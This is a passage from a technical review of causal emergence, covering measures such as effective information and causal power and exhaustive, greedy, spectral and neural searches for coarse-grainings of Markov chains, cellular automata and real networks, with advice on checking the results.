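Four of the fourteen coarser descriptions have a higher EI and a higher CP than the micro-description. All four keep d in its own group. Grouping d with a shuffling state removes about nine-tenths of the EI or more. In ab|cd, for example, the system moves into the group ab with probability 2/3 from c and 0 from d. Averaging the two states gives the group cd a row of (1/3, 2/3), which matches neither state's transition probabilities. The row for ab is (2/3, 1/3), and because the two rows are so similar, the next state gives little information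 about the present one.

The best partition gains 0.19 bits, while a coarser partition drawn at random loses 0.51 bits on average. So an analyst who tries one arbitrary grouping will usually find a loss, even though searching for the maximum would lead them to report emergence.

A complete search covers only the partitions the analyst allows. If the four states are the joint states of two binary elements, the 2013 rule for merging elements allows only five partitions. These include abc|d when d is the state 11, but not when d is 01. When d is 01, the five EIs are 0.08, 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so a complete search finds no emergence.

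### Following one path from micro to macro

The goal in the original theory was to find the single partition with the highest EI. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out that this theory did not penalize partitions for being inexact. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) stopped looking for a single best partition. A computer can be sensibly described as circuitry, as machine code or as an operating system, and keeping only the highest-scoring description would mean discarding the others.

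In the revised theory, the analyst tracks CP along a path of partitions, each formed by merging some groups of the previous one. Each step contributes its rise in CP, and the total rise is the amount of causal emergence. The path ends at the partition with the highest CP or, if several tie, at the one with the most groups. Hoel uses the longest path to that partition.

Hoel admits only partitions that reproduce the micro-dynamics. The test starts a random walker in every state, compares its expected position at the two levels over the next five steps, and rejects the partition if there is any discrepancy. (Whether inexact partitions deserve exclusion is a matter of dispute.)

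On the four-state chain, a suitable path runs from the micro-description through ab|c|d to abc|d. CP rises from 0.41 to 0.58 and then to 1, so the steps add 0.17 and 0.42, for a total of 0.59. In Hoel's first example, an eight-state chain in which four states have identical rows, CP rises from 0.66 to its maximum of 1 once those four form a single group, and further merging does not increase it.

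A second quantity, *emergent complexity*, measures how evenly the gains are spread across the steps. It is the entropy of the fractions obtained by dividing each gain by the total. It is zero if one step produces the whole gain, and highest if all steps produce equal gains. For the four-state chain it is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. Hoel compares two eight-state systems that both end in two groups of four. In one, the members of each group are interchangeable, most of the gain comes at the last step, and the complexity is 1.67 bits. In the other, one state in each group behaves differently from the others, the gains come earlier and are more even, and the complexity is 2.56 bits in the published version (2.07 in the preprint).

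These attributions depend on the path, and the rule does not always determine which path to take. For example, suppose a system has eight states in two blocks of four, and it moves at random within a block and never leaves it. One path to the two-block partition merges all the states in one block before merging any in the other, while another path alternates between the blocks.

| Merges made | CP, one block first | CP, alternating |
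|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both paths have six steps, every partition on them is lumpable, and the total rise is 0.67 on each. But the steps contribute differently to that total depending on the path, since the third merge is a loss on one and a gain on the other. Hoel lists the reliance on a single path as a limitation of the theory.

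### Scoring every partition

Jansma and Hoel removed that limitation by considering all the paths at once. Their procedure has four steps:

1. List every partition of the states.
2. Build the macro transition matrix for each one and calculate its CP, setting that description's own states with equal probability.
3. For each partition, find all the finer partitions from which further merging could produce it, and note the highest CP among them. The micro-description has nothing beneath it, so its baseline is 0.
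4. Subtract that baseline from the partition's own CP, and keep the partition only if the difference is positive.

Under the third step, a partition gets no credit for outscoring the micro-description if an intermediate grouping beneath it scores at least as high. On the four-state chain, the difference is 0.41 for the micro-description, 0.17 for each of the three partitions that merge two of a, b and c (such as ab|c|d), and 0.42 for abc|d, which is its lead over those three. The other ten partitions all have negative differences. The lowest is −1, for the partition that merges all four states, because abc|d lies beneath it with a perfect score. Hoel told a reader of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that negative differences are to be expected, because a grouping can make a description worse, and that only positive differences enter the hierarchy.

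CP cannot exceed 1, but the positive differences on this chain add up to 1.35 because three parallel groupings each receive credit for the same kind of improvement. The differences are therefore not shares of a fixed total. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the sum need not equal the maximum CP, but they value the rule because it is simple and clearly distinguishes between systems.

One six-state system has a micro-level CP of 0.63. Grouping its states into three well-chosen pairs raises the CP to 0.84, while a generic partition into three groups lowers it to 0.13. There are 90 ways to divide six states into three groups, and the number of groups alone is almost no guide to the CP, so the analyst has to say which states were grouped together.

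A five-state system with one source, two states that form a cycle and two sinks gives a rough check against intuition. Five of its 52 partitions make a positive contribution, and the largest contribution comes from the partition a person would probably choose, which groups the states into source, cycle and sinks. This is encouraging, though Jansma and Hoel built the system with that structure in mind.

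A system of eight states can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, and Jansma and Hoel scored every partition for each of five such systems. In a system made of two classes of interchangeable states, the contributions are concentrated among the coarsest descriptions, a pattern Jansma and Hoel call "top-heavy". Other systems are "bottom-heavy" or peak in between. A system with three source states, a three-state cycle and two alternating sinks is also top-heavy, with a similar spread of contributions across levels, but its partitions within a level differ much more from one another than those of the two-class system. This difference can't be seen from a single path, which includes only one partition at each level.

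Jansma and Hoel's paper keeps inexact partitions, unlike Hoel's earlier paper. They report that checking for exactness did not significantly change the results, but they do not show the data. On the four-state chain, the check changes nothing because every partition with a positive difference is lumpable.

### Systems with one contributing partition

Jansma and Hoel also built systems in which only one coarser partition contributes. They built these mainly from a cycle in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and moves to the next with probability 0.8. Merging the whole cycle hides the uncertainty about timing, but merging only part of it generally makes the system harder to predict, because the analyst no longer knows how close it is to leaving the merged group.

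The four-state chain also behaves this way if a, b and c form such a cycle instead of shuffling at random, while d stays as it was. The micro-level CP is then 0.73. Merging two members of the cycle lowers it to 0.59, and merging all three raises it to 1. Of the fourteen coarser partitions, only abc|d contributes, adding 0.27. Its macro transition matrix is the same as before, so the number of contributing partitions depends on how the states inside the group behave, even when the macro matrix doesn't show that behaviour.

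Jansma and Hoel's examples have up to 877 partitions, the number possible for seven states. Their count of one leaves out the micro-description, which also has a positive CP. They explain the result by saying that the dynamics do not become simpler at any level between the individual states and the full cycle. That is not quite true of every cycle. In a system with a four-state cycle and three states that never change, grouping alternate states of the cycle raises CP from 0.853 to 0.876, so a second partition contributes slightly. Cycles with an odd prime number of states cannot be subdivided regularly in this way.

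### The effect of finer micro-units

A complete search also changes how the result depends on the choice of micro-units. In the n-state version of the chain, the two-group description's gain in CP over the micro-description grows with every extra noisy state, from 0.59 with four states to 0.82 with eight. Under Jansma and Hoel's rule, the two-group description gets 0.42 in both cases, because its closest rival is always a description with three groups, two of them noisy, whose CP is 0.58 however many states the noisy groups contain.

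This makes it harder for an analyst to manufacture emergence by splitting noise into smaller pieces, but the results still depend on the micro-units. Every way of grouping the noisy states among themselves contributes positively, because each merger removes some pointless distinctions. With four states, five of the fifteen partitions contribute. With eight, 877 of the 4,140 do. The credit for the top grouping is stable, but the size of the hierarchy beneath it depends heavily on the micro-units, as does any average or count taken over that hierarchy.

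### When EI and CP disagree about the same partitions

The system of two four-state blocks shows that the measure and the partition cannot be judged separately. Merging each block into one state leaves EI at 1 bit but raises CP from 1/3 to 1. A complete search of the 4,139 coarser descriptions finds no emergence by EI, since none scores higher than the micro-description, although 86 equal it. By CP, the search finds a large hierarchy, in which 222 descriptions score higher than the micro-description and 210 of those also score higher than every description beneath them.

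Hoel uses a system of this kind to argue that EI misses real cases of causal emergence. He gradually shifts probability from moving between states within a block to staying in the same state, until each of the eight states leads only to itself. The blocks remain good macro-states throughout, with an EI of 1 bit and a CP of 1. The table gives the values at four stages.

| Probability of staying put | Micro EI (bits) | Gain in EI | Micro CP | Gain in CP |
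|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.625 | 1.45 | −0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.85 | 2.15 | −1.15 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Hoel finds it counterintuitive that EI shows no emergence even at the start, when the states within a block are indistinguishable. The gain in CP, by contrast, starts high and falls to zero as the micro-states become distinct. He attributes EI's result to its log₂ n factor, which gives a description a higher score simply for having more states and so prevents a fair comparison between levels.

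However, both descriptions of the original blocks contain the same 1 bit of information. CP rises only because that bit is divided by log₂ 8 = 3 in the micro description and by log₂ 2 = 1 in the macro description. The grouping also doesn't change the intervention distribution, because the blocks are equal in size, which leaves nothing for the analogy with error-correcting codes to explain.

Hoel counts this as a strength because critics had objected that the original theory found emergence only by imposing equal probabilities separately at each level, whereas CP rises in the block system without any reweighting. But a rise in CP supports a weaker claim. It means that the macro-description uses a larger share of its capacity to make distinctions, not necessarily that it carries more information about causes and effects. This result therefore gives an analyst a reason to prefer the blocks if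 the goal is to find the most compact description that loses nothing, but not if the goal is to know how much one can learn or control by working with them.

The two measures also disagree on the cycle example. Merging a, b and c, which form a cycle, lowers EI from 1.46 bits to 1 and raises CP from 0.73 to 1, so the system with "one emergent scale" has none by EI, the older measure. Hoel allows that an analyst who wants a single large and informative model can put the size factor back and weigh it against CP. The choice of measure therefore depends partly on the purpose of the description.

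### Cellular automata

Researchers had searched systematically for coarse descriptions of cellular automata well before the work on CP. An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each on or off, in which one of 256 possible rules determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. A coarse-graining replaces each block of N cells with one larger cell, and N time steps with one larger step. It is valid only if running the fine rule and then coarsening always gives the same result as coarsening and then running a coarse rule. Much like lumpability, this condition requires an exact match, and it involves no measure of causal strength.

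In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld were able to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They mapped which rules turn into which others using blocks of up to four cells, the largest their computing power allowed. Some complex rules became simple when coarse-grained, but they never found a simple rule that became complex.

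The number of possible maps makes it hard to compare them all for larger blocks. A block of N cells has 2ᴺ states, and a map assigns each state "on" or "off", so there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ maps. Two of these are useless because they send every block to the same value. That leaves 14 maps for blocks of two cells, 65,534 for four cells, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for seven.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used an ordinary laptop to cover every possible map for blocks of up to seven cells. Their algorithm builds a map by assigning "on" or "off" to one block pattern at a time, and abandons the map at the first contradiction. Suppose it is testing whether a map turns rule 196 into rule 192 with blocks of two, and has assigned 00 to "off" and 01 to "on". Starting from the cells 000100, two steps of rule 196 leave the middle pair as 01, which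 counts as "on". Rule 192 applied to off, on, off gives "off". All four maps that begin with those two assignments therefore fail, and the algorithm drops them together. It also makes any assignment that earlier ones force before trying others.

The search found 56 coarse-grainings between pairs of rules that searches of smaller blocks had missed, or 26 if mirror images and swaps of on and off count as the same. All of them appeared at blocks of five or six cells and none at seven, but Song and Grochow could not prove that larger blocks would yield no more. An exhaustive search of blocks up to four cells can therefore find no valid coarse description even when one exists at five.

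*Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (Balduzzi, 2011) does measure causal strength, but its search is much further from complete. It compares families of coarse-grainings of the Game of Life using an earlier form of effective information, which scores one output at a time. For a deterministic system, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of possible inputs to the number that lead to that output.

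In one test, Balduzzi fixed a three-by-three patch containing a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. He then moved a second patch around the grid as it had been twenty steps earlier, and measured the information for each position. The information was highest where the second patch lay on the glider's route, and zero where the patch was too far away or too close to affect the outcome. He also merged the states of a patch that had the same effect at a distance. As the distance grew, the number of distinct states fell from 512 to five: the four phases of the glider, and one class for everything that fails to arrive.

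To test whether the parts of a unit belong together, Balduzzi subtracted the information generated by the parts from that generated by the whole. This *excess information* was positive for gliders and negative for an empty stretch of grid, whose cells are redundant. It was zero for a unit made of two separate patches that could not interact. The sign therefore depended on which cells he grouped together. Excess information was also negative for the stable patterns of a small Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which groups of units settle into stored states. He therefore did not count those patterns as emergent, even though no single unit produces them.

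These tests measure how a score changes with one feature of the grouping, such as its position. The clear peaks make it unlikely that the gliders stood out by chance, but the tests cannot rule out a better description among the groupings not tested. Balduzzi calls his definition of emergence provisional because he examined only a small fraction of the possible coarse-grainings of two kinds of automaton.

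### Small systems with known matrices

The number of partitions grows faster than exponentially with the number of states.

| States | Partitions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15 |
| 8 | 4,140 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 16 | about 10.5 billion |
| 32 | about 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Four binary elements have 16 joint states, and five have 32. Jansma and Hoel reached 40 states only by sampling promising sequences of mergers instead of scoring every partition. Even that is far fewer than the roughly one trillion states of a system with forty binary elements. The complete searches don't show whether the pattern found with eight states, in which a minority of partitions contribute, continues in systems that large.

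Jansma and Hoel also chose their systems to display different kinds of hierarchy. Their results prove that each kind is possible, but estimating how common emergence is would require sampling systems from a population of interest, such as circuits or trained networks. Their search covers groupings of states, and they note that a transition matrix doesn't uniquely determine the elements or mechanisms behind it. The partition it selects may therefore not match any natural grouping of neurons.

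When an analyst estimates the matrix from data, instead of knowing it exactly as Jansma and Hoel do, a complete search can also produce apparent emergence from chance patterns. Suppose a four-state system moves from every state to every state with equal probability, so its true CP is 0 under every partition. An analyst who observes one transition from each state might see a and b both lead to a, and c and d both lead to c. The estimated matrix then gives the micro-description a CP of 0.5 and the partition ab|cd a CP of 1, the maximum. More data would correct this error, but an analyst who tries thousands of partitions and reports the best will tend to select whichever one fits the remaining noise.

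## Searching for partitions in larger networks

The number of possible partitions of n items, called the nth *Bell number*, rises from 4,140 for eight items to about 5.2 × 10¹³ for twenty and about 1.6 × 10³⁵ for forty. A computer that scored a million partitions per second would take about twenty months to score them all for twenty items, and about 5 × 10²¹ years for forty. Hoel points out that most partitions are poor descriptions of the system, so sampling them at random helps little. For larger systems, researchers therefore use *heuristic* searches, which score a small number of promising partitions and cannot guarantee that the best one is among them.

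Most of these searches work on networks and treat each node as a state that a random walker can occupy. They differ in which partitions they try and therefore which they can miss.

### Merging neighbours one pair at a time

In *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, the later version of their 2019 paper, Klein and Hoel (2020) use a *greedy* search, which immediately accepts any merger that improves the score. The search puts the nodes in random order and starts with the first. It lists that node's *Markov blanket*, which consists of the nodes that lead to it, the nodes it leads to, and any other nodes that lead to those. It then merges the starting node with each listed node in turn, recalculating the EI of the whole network each time. If EI rises, the search keeps the merger and adds the new member's blanket to the list. When the list runs out, the search moves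 on to the next ungrouped node.

For example, in a star of five nodes, each of the four outer nodes leads only to the hub, and the hub leads to each outer node with probability 1/4. The network's EI is 0.72 bits. The outer nodes are not linked to one another, but they are in one another's blankets because they all lead to the hub. Merging two of them raises EI to 0.81 bits, adding a third raises it to 0.92, and adding the fourth raises it to 1. Merging the hub with an outer node at the start would lower EI to 0.37, so the search rejects that merger. It ends with the hub in one group and all the outer nodes in the other, which is the best partition of a star.

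The method works here because every step towards the best partition is an improvement, which is not always the case. Suppose states a, b and c form a noisy cycle, where the system stays put with probability 0.15, moves forward with probability 0.6 and moves back with probability 0.25, while a fourth state, d, never changes. The micro EI is 0.985 bits. Merging any two members of the cycle lowers it to 0.964, but merging all three raises it to 1. A greedy search tries only the pairs, rejects them all and finds no emergence. It misses a gain of only 0.015 bits in this example, but its output doesn't show that a better partition exists.

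Recalculating EI takes on the order of n² operations, and there can be about n²/2 pairs to test, so the worst-case running time grows as n⁴. Doubling the size of the network can make the search sixteen times as long.

### Spectral clustering and gradient descent

Griebenow, Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Finding the right scale of a network*, compared the greedy search with two alternatives. One is a form of *spectral clustering*, which groups nodes by using the eigenvectors of the transition matrix, the patterns over the nodes that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. It has four steps:

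1. Calculate the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches them. Discard any eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero, and multiply each of the others by its eigenvalue.
2. Describe each node by the list of its entries in these eigenvectors.
3. Calculate the distance between every two nodes from the angle between their lists. If two nodes are not in each other's Markov blankets, set the distance to infinity.
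4. Group nodes that lie within a threshold distance of one another, using a standard clustering algorithm called OPTICS. Repeat this for a range of thresholds, calculate EI for each resulting partition, and keep the best.

The search produces a few candidate partitions of the network, one for each threshold, and uses EI only to pick among them, so it never has to choose among individual mergers. Griebenow and colleagues try several thresholds because the best one depends on the network and is hard to predict.

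They justify the first step by linking zero eigenvalues to degeneracy. If two different distributions of walkers lead to the same distribution at the next step, the matrix turns the difference between them into zero. A star of n nodes has n − 2 independent differences of this kind, and it gains a great deal from grouping. A typical *Erdős–Rényi* network, in which every possible link exists with the same probability, has none and gains almost nothing. Griebenow and colleagues call the deeper connection between these facts a speculation. (Other researchers have turned a related idea into measures that need no partition at all.)

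The second alternative is *gradient descent*, which improves a set of numbers by repeated small adjustments and is used to train most neural networks. It cannot work directly on a partition, because a node is either in a group or not, so Griebenow and colleagues give each node a probability of belonging to each group. EI changes smoothly with these probabilities, and the algorithm adjusts them until they settle, usually with each node firmly in one group. The starting probabilities are random, so two runs on the same network may give different partitions. The result also depends on the size of the adjustments and the number the analyst allows.

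Griebenow and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, but left it out of their results because it was much slower and found less emergence.

### Results on preferential-attachment networks

For the comparison, Griebenow and colleagues grew networks by *preferential attachment*. Each new node links to an existing node with probability proportional to kᵅ, where k is the number of links that node already has. When α is 0, every existing node is equally likely to be chosen. As α rises above 1, a few hubs come to have most of the links, and at high values the network is nearly a star.

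On networks of 150 nodes, the spectral method was several orders of magnitude faster than the greedy search and gradient descent at every value of α. The greedy search was faster than gradient descent on small networks but slower on large ones. The greedy and spectral methods found similar amounts of causal emergence, though the spectral method found slightly more as the networks grew. Gradient descent found less than both, especially where the gain was subtle.

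With all three methods, there was almost no emergence for α below 1 and a substantial amount above it. Klein and Hoel had found the largest gains for α between 1.5 and 3, where the best descriptions are intermediate ones with many macro-nodes of different sizes. The greedy search and gradient descent took longest near the lower end of this range, around α = 1.5, while the run time of the spectral method stayed roughly constant across α.

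This is probably because the search has few choices to make at either extreme. At low α, hardly any merger raises EI, so the greedy search soon stops. In a near-star, almost every merger of two outer nodes raises EI, and these mergers all lead towards the same partition. In between, the network has several hubs with their own followers, and each merger changes which others are worth making.

The greedy and spectral methods agree closely, but both can miss the maximum EI because neither pairs nodes outside each other's Markov blankets. Such a pairing can sometimes raise EI, although Griebenow and colleagues say it cannot. Suppose a system has ten states. Eight never change, the ninth moves at random to one of the first four, and the tenth moves at random to one of the other four. EI is 2.60 bits. The ninth and tenth states are not in each other's blankets, yet merging them with plain averaging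 raises EI to 2.67 bits, because the analyst now sets the system to a noisy state one time in nine instead of two times in ten. No single merger within Markov blankets raises EI. The merged state describes neither of its members well, so an analyst may prefer to miss it.

The comparison also measures only how much EI each method gained, and two methods can gain the same amount with different partitions.

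### Following several greedy paths

Jansma and Hoel needed a different kind of search because they credit many partitions instead of looking for the best one. Their *branching greedy* search starts with every state in its own group and scores every merger of two groups by CP. It keeps the three best mergers (a default the analyst can change). From each of these, it repeatedly makes the best available merger until only one group remains, and records every partition along the way. It then takes the best of the three mergers as its new starting point and repeats the process.

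Unlike Klein and Hoel's search, the branching search keeps merging even when the score falls. In the cycle from the previous section, merging two members lowers CP and only merging all three raises it, so a search that accepts only improvements would never make the first merge. The branching search makes that merge and goes on to find the best partition.

For forty states, the search needs about 314,000 calculations of CP, which is easily manageable, and records at most about 2,300 of the 1.6 × 10³⁵ possible partitions. Jansma and Hoel credit a partition with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among the finer partitions beneath it, but the search can compare it only with those it has recorded. If the search has missed a finer partition with a higher CP than those, it gives the coarser partition too much credit and overstates the contribution of that scale. It can also understate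 the highest CP in the system if it misses the partition that has it.

Jansma and Hoel applied the method to preferential-attachment networks of forty nodes, five for each value of α. Below α = 1, the contributions were concentrated near the micro level. They shifted towards coarse descriptions between α = 1 and α = 1.5, and were most varied around α = 1. This broadly matches what the earlier searches found with EI, so the change near α = 1 does not depend on one algorithm or one measure. The finer details are less certain because there were only five networks per setting.

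### Learning the map from data

The methods described so far start from a known transition matrix or network. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from recordings of a system's behaviour and trains neural networks to find both the coarse-graining map and the macro-dynamics. The method, NIS+ (Neural Information Squeezer Plus), has an encoder that turns p measured quantities into q macro-variables, a predictor that estimates the next values of those macro-variables, and a decoder that turns the estimates into predictions of the original quantities.

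Maximizing EI alone can lead to trivial macro-descriptions, so the method requires the decoded predictions to stay close to the data. In practice, training minimizes

Σ w(xₜ) |yₜ − g(yₜ₊₁)| + λ |x̂ₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁|

Here x is the micro-state, x̂ its predicted value and y the macro-state. The function g is an additional network that estimates the present macro-state from the next one. It is accurate only if different present states lead to recognizably different futures, which a high EI requires. The weight w is larger for macro-states that are rare in the data, so that all macro-states count in training as if they were equally common. This imitates the equal-probability interventions in the definition of EI. The number λ sets the importance of accurate prediction.

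The analyst still has to choose q, the number of macro-variables. Causal emergence is measured as the EI per dimension with q macro-variables minus the EI per dimension with all p micro-variables. For a simulated flock of sixteen birds, described by 64 positions and velocities, Yang and colleagues used eight macro-variables because that number gave the most causal emergence.

The choice of q strongly affected the results in Yang and colleagues' brain-imaging data. The recordings came from 830 people who watched the same film clip, and the researchers first reduced each recording to 100 brain regions. They trained the system on 800 people and tested its predictions on the other 30. It predicted best with q = 1 and q = 27, and over several steps the errors grew more slowly with q = 27. But causal emergence was highest with q = 1 and negative with q = 27. The sign of the result therefore depends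 on whether the analyst chooses q by multi-step prediction error or by causal emergence.

Yang and colleagues prefer q = 1 and suggest that the good predictions with q = 27 may come from overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. This explanation is doubtful because the predictions were for people outside the training data, and overfitting usually makes such predictions worse. In recordings of fifty other people at rest, emergence peaked at q = 7, so the preferred number of macro-variables also changed with what the people were doing.

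### Networks from biology and technology

Klein and Hoel applied their search to real networks from two public databases. They first calculated CP for 84 networks, including food webs, the wiring of animal brains, power grids, friendships and citations. Biological networks had the lowest average and technological networks the highest, so Klein and Hoel compared these two categories for causal emergence. Many of the networks were too large to search whole, so they took connected samples of 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes from each one by starting at a random node and expanding outwards. They took twenty samples of each size where possible.

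The biological samples showed significantly more causal emergence, and the difference grew with the size of the sample. Klein and Hoel suggest that this may help explain why biological systems are hard to understand, since they can look noisy at one level and orderly at another. However, this result partly depends on the first one. Klein and Hoel note that a network with a low CP has more room to improve. The category with the lower micro-level score was therefore more likely to show the larger gain. The twenty samples from one network also overlap or resemble one another, so a statistical test that treats them as independent will make the difference look more certain than it is.

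Klein and Hoel say that if a network's links are merely correlations, EI describes the network's structure and not the causal relationships within it.

In most of their macro-nodes, Klein and Hoel weight each member by how often a walker visits it in the long run. To test how accurate this weighting is, they released walkers on the original and coarse versions of 1,000 simulated networks of 25 to 35 nodes, and compared where the walkers were likely to be after each step. After 1,000 steps, the walkers' likely positions still differed between the two versions in only four networks. For the real networks, they rejected macro-nodes that were still inaccurate after 500 steps.

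This test is weaker than the numbers make it look. With these weights, the coarse network has the same long-run visiting frequencies as the original for any partition, so if the walkers settle down at both levels, the two versions must eventually agree. EI describes a single step, so the early steps are the ones that matter for it. Of the fifteen networks for which Klein and Hoel show the early errors, eight had no error from the start and the others had small errors. That is better evidence that the macro-nodes are accurate, but it comes from a few small networks. The comparison also covers only the nodes left ungrouped, with all the macro-nodes counted as one place.

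*Evolution and emergence* (Klein, Hoel and colleagues, 2021) applied the faster spectral search to the protein networks of 1,840 species. Each node is a protein, and each link joins two proteins that can interact. The networks of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and yeast) had a lower average CP than those of bacteria, 0.72 against 0.77, and gained more from grouping. The researchers call their partitions "locally optimal", which means that better ones may exist.

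Klein and colleagues also tested how far the result depends on the micro-description. The databases record which proteins can bind but not how often they do, so in the main analysis they treated all of a protein's partners as equally likely. When they gave the links other weights and searched for the macro-nodes again, the difference between the two kinds of organism remained. This makes it less likely that the equal weights produced the difference, but it does not show that the search found the right groups in any one species.

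### Two errors in opposite directions

When the transition matrix is known exactly, a heuristic search may underestimate the maximum but cannot overestimate it, because every score it reports belongs to an actual partition. A positive gain therefore shows that there is emergence on the chosen measure, but failing to find a gain does not rule emergence out.

When the analyst estimates the matrix from data, the search favours partitions that happen to fit the noise. Suppose ten partitions have the same true score, and their estimated scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits. The highest estimate will exceed the true score by 0.08 bits on average. With a thousand partitions, the excess is 0.16 bits. The errors for real partitions are not independent, since many partitions share most of their groups, so the excess is usually smaller. A more thorough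 search still increases it, although such a search is less likely to miss the highest-scoring partition.

Limited data also distort the micro-description. If the next state is completely random, the true EI is 0, but an estimate from N observed transitions among n states will be too high by about (n − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits. With 1,000 transitions, that is 0.26 bits for twenty states and 0.01 bits for five. This error raises the estimated EI of the micro-description more than that of a fixed grouping, so sparse data can hide emergence as well as make it appear where there is none. These errors need not cancel out, and an analyst cannot tell from the size of a gain which is larger.

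### Near-tied partitions

Even if the estimated gain is correct, the partition that produced it may be one of many with nearly the same score. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in *community detection*, the search for groups of nodes with many links among themselves. The usual score there is *modularity*, the proportion of links that fall within groups minus the proportion expected if the links were random. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, showed that high modularity can be very weak evidence of which nodes belong together.

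Their argument begins with a network of k distinct groups of similar size, joined by few links. Wrongly merging two of the groups lowers the modularity by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for twenty groups. The number of ways to combine the groups lies between 2ᵏ⁻¹ and the kth Bell number, or between about 524,000 and 5.2 × 10¹³ for twenty groups. As the number of groups grows, there are more wrong mergers and each carries a smaller penalty. The best partition is therefore hardest to identify in strongly modular networks, where the method ought to work best.

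Good and colleagues measured how much the high-scoring partitions differ using the *variation of information*, which is the uncertainty that remains about each partition when the other is known, added together. It is zero for identical partitions. Suppose one partition of eight nodes separates the first four from the last four, and another separates odd from even numbers. Knowing a node's group in one partition doesn't help predict its group in the other, so the variation of information is 2 bits, even though both partitions consist of two groups of four.

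They applied this to the metabolic network of a bacterium, with 482 nodes, by running many searches from random starting points. The high-scoring partitions differed in the main divisions of the network. If they had differed only in small groups, merging those groups should have removed most of the distance between the partitions. But keeping the nine largest groups and merging the rest reduced the average distance by only 0.05 per cent. Almost half the distance remained even when only the two largest groups were kept.

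Good and colleagues expect other scores for finding groups to have the same problem, but they did not study EI, which rewards different groupings than modularity does. Klein and Hoel simulated networks of 100 nodes in two clusters and treated each cluster as a macro-node. Two separate, densely linked clusters have high modularity whether or not they are equal in size, but grouping them produced causal emergence only when their sizes differed. In most of the simulated networks, grouping lowered EI.

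Ties still occur with EI, sometimes in very large numbers. In a star with 149 outer nodes, the best partition puts all the outer nodes in one group and has an EI of 1 bit. Splitting them into two groups gives an EI of 0.92 bits however they are divided, so about 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ partitions tie. A search that stopped one merger too early would report about 91 per cent of the star's actual gain, but its division of the outer nodes into two groups would be arbitrary.

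Good and colleagues used this kind of near-tie to explain why very different community detection algorithms all find high scores but return different groups. They are particularly wary of algorithms that always give the same answer for the same network, including spectral methods, because the consistency hides the alternatives. The spectral search for causal emergence also gives the same answer every time, so its speed and repeatability are not evidence that its groups are the only good ones.

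### How to check a search result

A convincing result needs evidence that the search came close to the maximum, that the groups are not arbitrary, and that the gain is larger than chance would produce. A few additional calculations can provide this evidence, and the published studies include some of them.

The simplest check is to repeat the search, perhaps a hundred times, with a new random order of nodes or new random starting probabilities each time. If the best score is still rising after many runs, the search has probably not reached the maximum. If the method has no random element, the analyst can change the link weights slightly or use a different algorithm. Yang and colleagues repeated their training five times on a simulated epidemic and ten times on the brain recordings, and reported the spread of the results. Klein and Hoel's twenty repetitions used different samples, so they measure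 variation within a network rather than the reliability of the search. Jansma and Hoel follow three branches at each step, but all three begin from the same choice of best mergers.

The analyst should then keep every partition whose score is close to the best, say within the estimated error, and measure the distances between them. If the distances are small, the analyst can safely interpret the groups. If they are large, the analyst can still report the gain, but should claim only the groupings that recur. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide to community detection in brain networks, recommends combining near-optimal partitions into *consensus clusters*, groups of nodes that most of the partitions place together. This method needs a varied set of partitions. In Good and colleagues' bacterial network, the partitions found by a popular fast algorithm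 varied less than half as much in average link density as those found by a broader search. Repeating one algorithm can therefore make the groups look more certain than they are. Klein and Hoel, Griebenow and colleagues, and Jansma and Hoel report how much emergence there is or how it is distributed across levels, but not the distances between near-tied partitions.

To test whether a gain is larger than chance would produce, the analyst can run the same search on randomized networks, with the same number of repetitions. The comparison then accounts for the effect of choosing the best of many partitions. If the real network gains more than each of 99 randomized ones, a gain that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

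What a comparison with random networks can show depends on which features they share with the real ones. Klein and Hoel ran their search on Erdős–Rényi networks and found only slight emergence, mostly in networks so sparse that they fell into small pieces, so the search does not find large gains in every network. But Erdős–Rényi networks lack the hubs that real networks have, and hubs alone can produce causal emergence. A stricter comparison rewires the links at random while keeping the number of links at each node. Klein and Hoel say that such networks would tend to show little or no emergence, but they do not report testing this. It is false for a star, because rewiring a star this way, without self-links or duplicate links, always reproduces it, along with its whole gain. The gain would still be real, but it would come from the number of links at each node and not from any further pattern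 in how they are arranged. Klein and Hoel do not apply this test to the difference between biological and technological networks, which could turn out to be largely a difference in hubs.

Finally, when the transition matrix is estimated from data, the analyst can choose the partition using one part of the data and calculate the gain using another. Both the micro and macro scores must come from the second part. A partition that fitted accidental patterns in the first part will lose its advantage, because those patterns are unlikely to recur. The simulated networks of Griebenow and colleagues and of Jansma and Hoel do not need this check, since their matrices are exact. For a network of proteins, the nearest equivalent would be a second, independent set of measured interactions. Yang and colleagues set aside thirty people but report only prediction errors for them. To test for emergence, one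 would keep the trained encoder, re-estimate the micro- and macro-dynamics from the thirty recordings, and check whether the single macro-variable still had the higher EI.

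## Spectral measures that need no partition

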